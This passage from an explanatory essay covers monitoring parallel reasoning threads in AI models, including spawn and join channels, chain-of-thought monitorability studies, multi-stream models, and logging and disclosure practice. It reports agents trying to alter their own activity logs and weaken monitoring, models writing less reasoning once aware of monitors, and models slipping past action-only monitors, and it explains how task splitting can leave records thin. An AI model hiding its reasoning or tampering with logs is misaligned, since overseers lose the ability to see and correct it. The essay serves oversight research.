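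Developers can use different scopes for different checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system: probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, and automated investigation, with people responding to what these find. For threads, a sensible version would run checks that need little compute on every child while it works, and save the combined reading for runs that a check has flagged or that involve irreversible actions. It would still miss plans like the outing when no thread looks odd by itself, so the developer should also give the combined reading to a random sample of ordinary runs.

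### Does a join force reasoning into text?

Splitting reasoning across threads should arguably make oversight easier. Within a single context, each new token can draw on the cached intermediate results of every earlier token, which can contain information that the model never wrote down. In a design such as Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, the parent has no access to its children's cached results. A monitor can read both the spawn string, which is the child's only source of information about the parent's plans, and the return message, which is the parent's only source of information from the child.

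Let R be the child's record, M its message, C the rest of the parent's context and A the text that the parent writes next. The model generates A from C and M alone, so

I(A; R | C, M) = 0.

That is, for someone who already has C and M, the rest of the record doesn't help predict what the parent will write. The message's length also limits how much information it can pass on, however much the child worked out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so a 100-token message can carry at most about 1,660 bits.

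This is correct when the join passes only text. It fails if the child can also reach the parent through shared files or a message board, unless the monitor reads those too. It would also fail if the parent received the child's cached results along with the message.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument covers only what the parent uses. The equation sets no minimum on how much M reveals about anything else a monitor is looking for. "Booked for Friday" is all the parent needs to continue, and it contains nothing about money. A child's tool calls also have effects outside the model, and these never pass through the join.

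The text may also mean something different to the parent than to an outside reader. For example, a thread may write "confirmed" for a result that is right 90% of the time. Having a different model paraphrase each message, as in the Test 3 control, can help reveal such differences. If the parent then does much worse, either the original wording carried information beyond its plain meaning or the paraphrasing damaged the message.

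A monitor that finds too little in the message can read the child's record, if the child wrote its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring relies on hard problems forcing a model to write out its reasoning, but delegation splits a hard problem into easier ones. Suppose a model can solve a problem without writing if it would take a strong student 40 minutes or less. The model would have to write something to solve an hour-long problem. If it split that problem into three 20-minute parts, every child could return a correct result and leave an almost empty record.

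Splitting isn't the only cause of this. A single chain could also contain three interim results and little else, and the join at least guarantees that the results appear as text. But it guarantees nothing more, so a monitor that searched the records for an explanation might not find one.

### How much models can do without writing

The 40 minutes is close to a real measurement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release. On December 2, 2026, Taylor and colleagues published AISI's findings on how easy those models are to monitor. They conclude that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected in May, when it published *Loss of Oversight*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews.

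*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of the tests, in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The researchers rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition mathematics student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. These ratings estimate the difficulty of mathematics problems. They don't directly measure how much of a search or plan a model could work out without writing it down.

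In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would omit things in ordinary use. In a third test, set in a simulated environment, a monitor read only the models' actions. Recent models got past it more often than earlier ones, but it still caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions.

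According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. In a system with threads, it is therefore worth checking the spawn string for mentions of monitoring, since even a casual one could shorten the record that the monitor needs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

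OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion on November 10. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. As proxies for success at catching misbehaviour, it measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

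A better base model (the model after pretraining) could do more reasoning without writing it out. The study measures base model quality by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

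The link with perplexity matters in practice because much of the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. The LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation and argues that better perplexity consistently leads to more unwritten ability. The correlation alone doesn't establish this causal claim, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, and they may differ in design.

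The causes are disputed for particular models. OpenAI says that Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of its architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for the model, objects that this overlooks changes in the pretraining text, which may now contain many descriptions of laboratories monitoring their models. OpenAI later found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, but this doesn't contradict its account of Astra, because those changes may not have made Astra harder to monitor.

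The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed too. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The leading models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of these instructions, and often kept failing after noting the failure in their reasoning. One open model's control over its reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase such control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, so developers of systems like Adaptive Parallel Reasoning would have to measure it in their own models.

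The AISI and OpenAI results measure what models can do with and without written reasoning, so they are not evidence about joins or about whether splitting that reasoning makes it harder to monitor. They do affect how far a monitor can rely on the records of child threads, because a capable model may solve a small subtask without writing much down.

Short child threads may make it easier for a model to keep content out of the reasoning that a monitor reads. AISI found that models struggled to do this in very long reasoning, and OpenAI's March study found that control decreased as models reasoned for longer. AsyncThink's mathematics experiments, for example, limited each child thread to a few hundred tokens. Researchers could test for this effect by giving a model the same instruction about its reasoning with and without child threads, and comparing how often it complies.

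### Parallel streams that read one another

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) presents parallel text as an aid to monitoring. Its model writes several streams side by side instead of spawning and joining threads. At every step, it adds one token to each stream, or a blank if there is nothing to add. Each new token can depend on everything in every stream up to the previous step. Nothing is summarised or discarded, because the streams never merge.

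They expect an extra stream to help because a model uses its ordinary chain of thought to work on the task. If the task is a mathematics problem, the model has little reason to write there that it has noticed something odd about the request. An extra stream that is not used to solve the problem leaves room for such remarks.

To test this, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to use ten streams: one for input, one for the visible answer and eight for internal reasoning, each with a different role. The training data consisted of 3,864 conversations written by leading models. They trained a smaller model the same way and used a language model to judge the results. The table gives each score as a share of cases.

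| Measure | Qwen3-8B | With streams | Qwen3.5-27B | With streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions possible monitoring | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Reasoning mentions it but the answer doesn't | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Monitor correctly classifies covert behaviour | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning raises a relevant concern that the answer omits | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

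Su and colleagues write that streams improved all four measures, but the second measure fell slightly in the larger model. The increase in concerns is much clearer than the gains in classifying covert behaviour, which are uncertain because the larger model's 95% intervals overlap (0.14 to 0.38 without streams and 0.30 to 0.58 with them). Even with streams, the monitor misclassified the behaviour more than half the time, though with six categories random guessing would be right only about one time in six.

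It is less clear that the streams caused it. In their speed and security tests, Su and colleagues compared the stream model with an ordinary single-stream model trained on the same material, but in the monitoring test they compared the stream models with the original Qwen models, which had no such training. The stream models may have learned to voice concerns from the conversations written by leading models, and a model trained on the same remarks in a single chain of thought might have done as well. The models also had little training by current standards, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning for correct answers might teach a model to leave the extra streams blank.

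The last measure gives a stream model credit for a concern that appears in its reasoning but not in its answer, because a monitor can find it in the reasoning. If a child thread did the same, its record would contain the concern but the message it returns to the parent at the join would not, which could be a failure of report faithfulness. Only someone who reads the internal text benefits. *Multi-Stream LLMs* therefore supports reading all the records together more than it supports relying on return messages.

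Streams also lack the narrow channel that made joins attractive. One stream can use another's cached results as well as its words, so information can pass between them without appearing in the text. A designer therefore has more to read but can't be sure that the text includes everything the threads pass to each other.

Another experiment suggests how a monitor might avoid waiting for threads to join. Su and colleagues gave small models an audit stream that checked a solution while another stream was still writing it. On a set of logic problems, the smaller of two models scored 65.7% with the audit stream, compared with 65.0% when a single-stream model reviewed its work afterwards. It also finished about 42% sooner with the audit stream. The audit stream checked for errors in reasoning rather than misbehaviour, and it was part of the model it was checking, so it couldn't replace an independent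 monitor.

### What to log and what to disclose

All four scopes are available afterwards only if the operator keeps the records. A monitor that follows events across threads needs more than the text, tool results and links required to check a single message.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The spawn string and any context the child inherited | Tells a reader what the child had to do and what it knew |
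| The time of every tool call | Puts actions from different threads in order |
| How each thread ended | Separates a finished message from one that the software cut off |
| Messages that the parent never collected | Preserves findings and warnings that the parent didn't use |
| Each version of shared files and posts | Traces information that bypassed the join |
| The text that the monitor read, and when | Shows whether a missed problem was ever in front of it |

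The software that runs the threads should write the log to storage that no thread can access, so that the agents cannot edit it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their reasoning stayed transparent as they did so. METR, an independent evaluator, found no sign that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

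Privacy is a bigger concern than the cost of storage, because the records contain users' documents and whatever the children found in their searches. An operator should set a retention period, restrict access and record who reads what. If the period is too short, an investigator who learns of an incident months later will have only the messages.

Several disclosure proposals for chain-of-thought monitoring would work for threads with small changes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends developing standard measures and including the results in the documents that accompany each model. *Transparency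 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for third-party access to the reasoning and for four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning adds to detection. An audit in the same paper found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omitted at least one of the four.

For a model with threads, a detection rate is of little use unless the developer states which scope it applies to. A rate measured on full records does not measure how well a deployed monitor performs when it reads only the parent. Developers could run the same test at all four scopes and publish sensitivity and false alarms for each. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets and scoring code that could serve as a starting point, though the test runs would have to include spawns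 and joins.

Outside evaluators could check how much of the reasoning is monitored. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company test a series of claims, beginning with the claim that monitors operate wherever the company uses its agents internally. A company could satisfy that wording by monitoring every parent thread and no child threads, so it should report the share of threads, and of generated text, that its monitors read.

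Developers should also disclose how much reasoning their models can do without writing it down. Redwood Research proposes independently verified reports on *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Evaluators could rely on interviews with staff, with a way for employees to report false statements, so that the company wouldn't have to reveal its designs. For models that use parallel threads, the report should specify whether a join passes only text. If it also passes cached results, a chain of unwritten computation can continue from the child thread into the parent.
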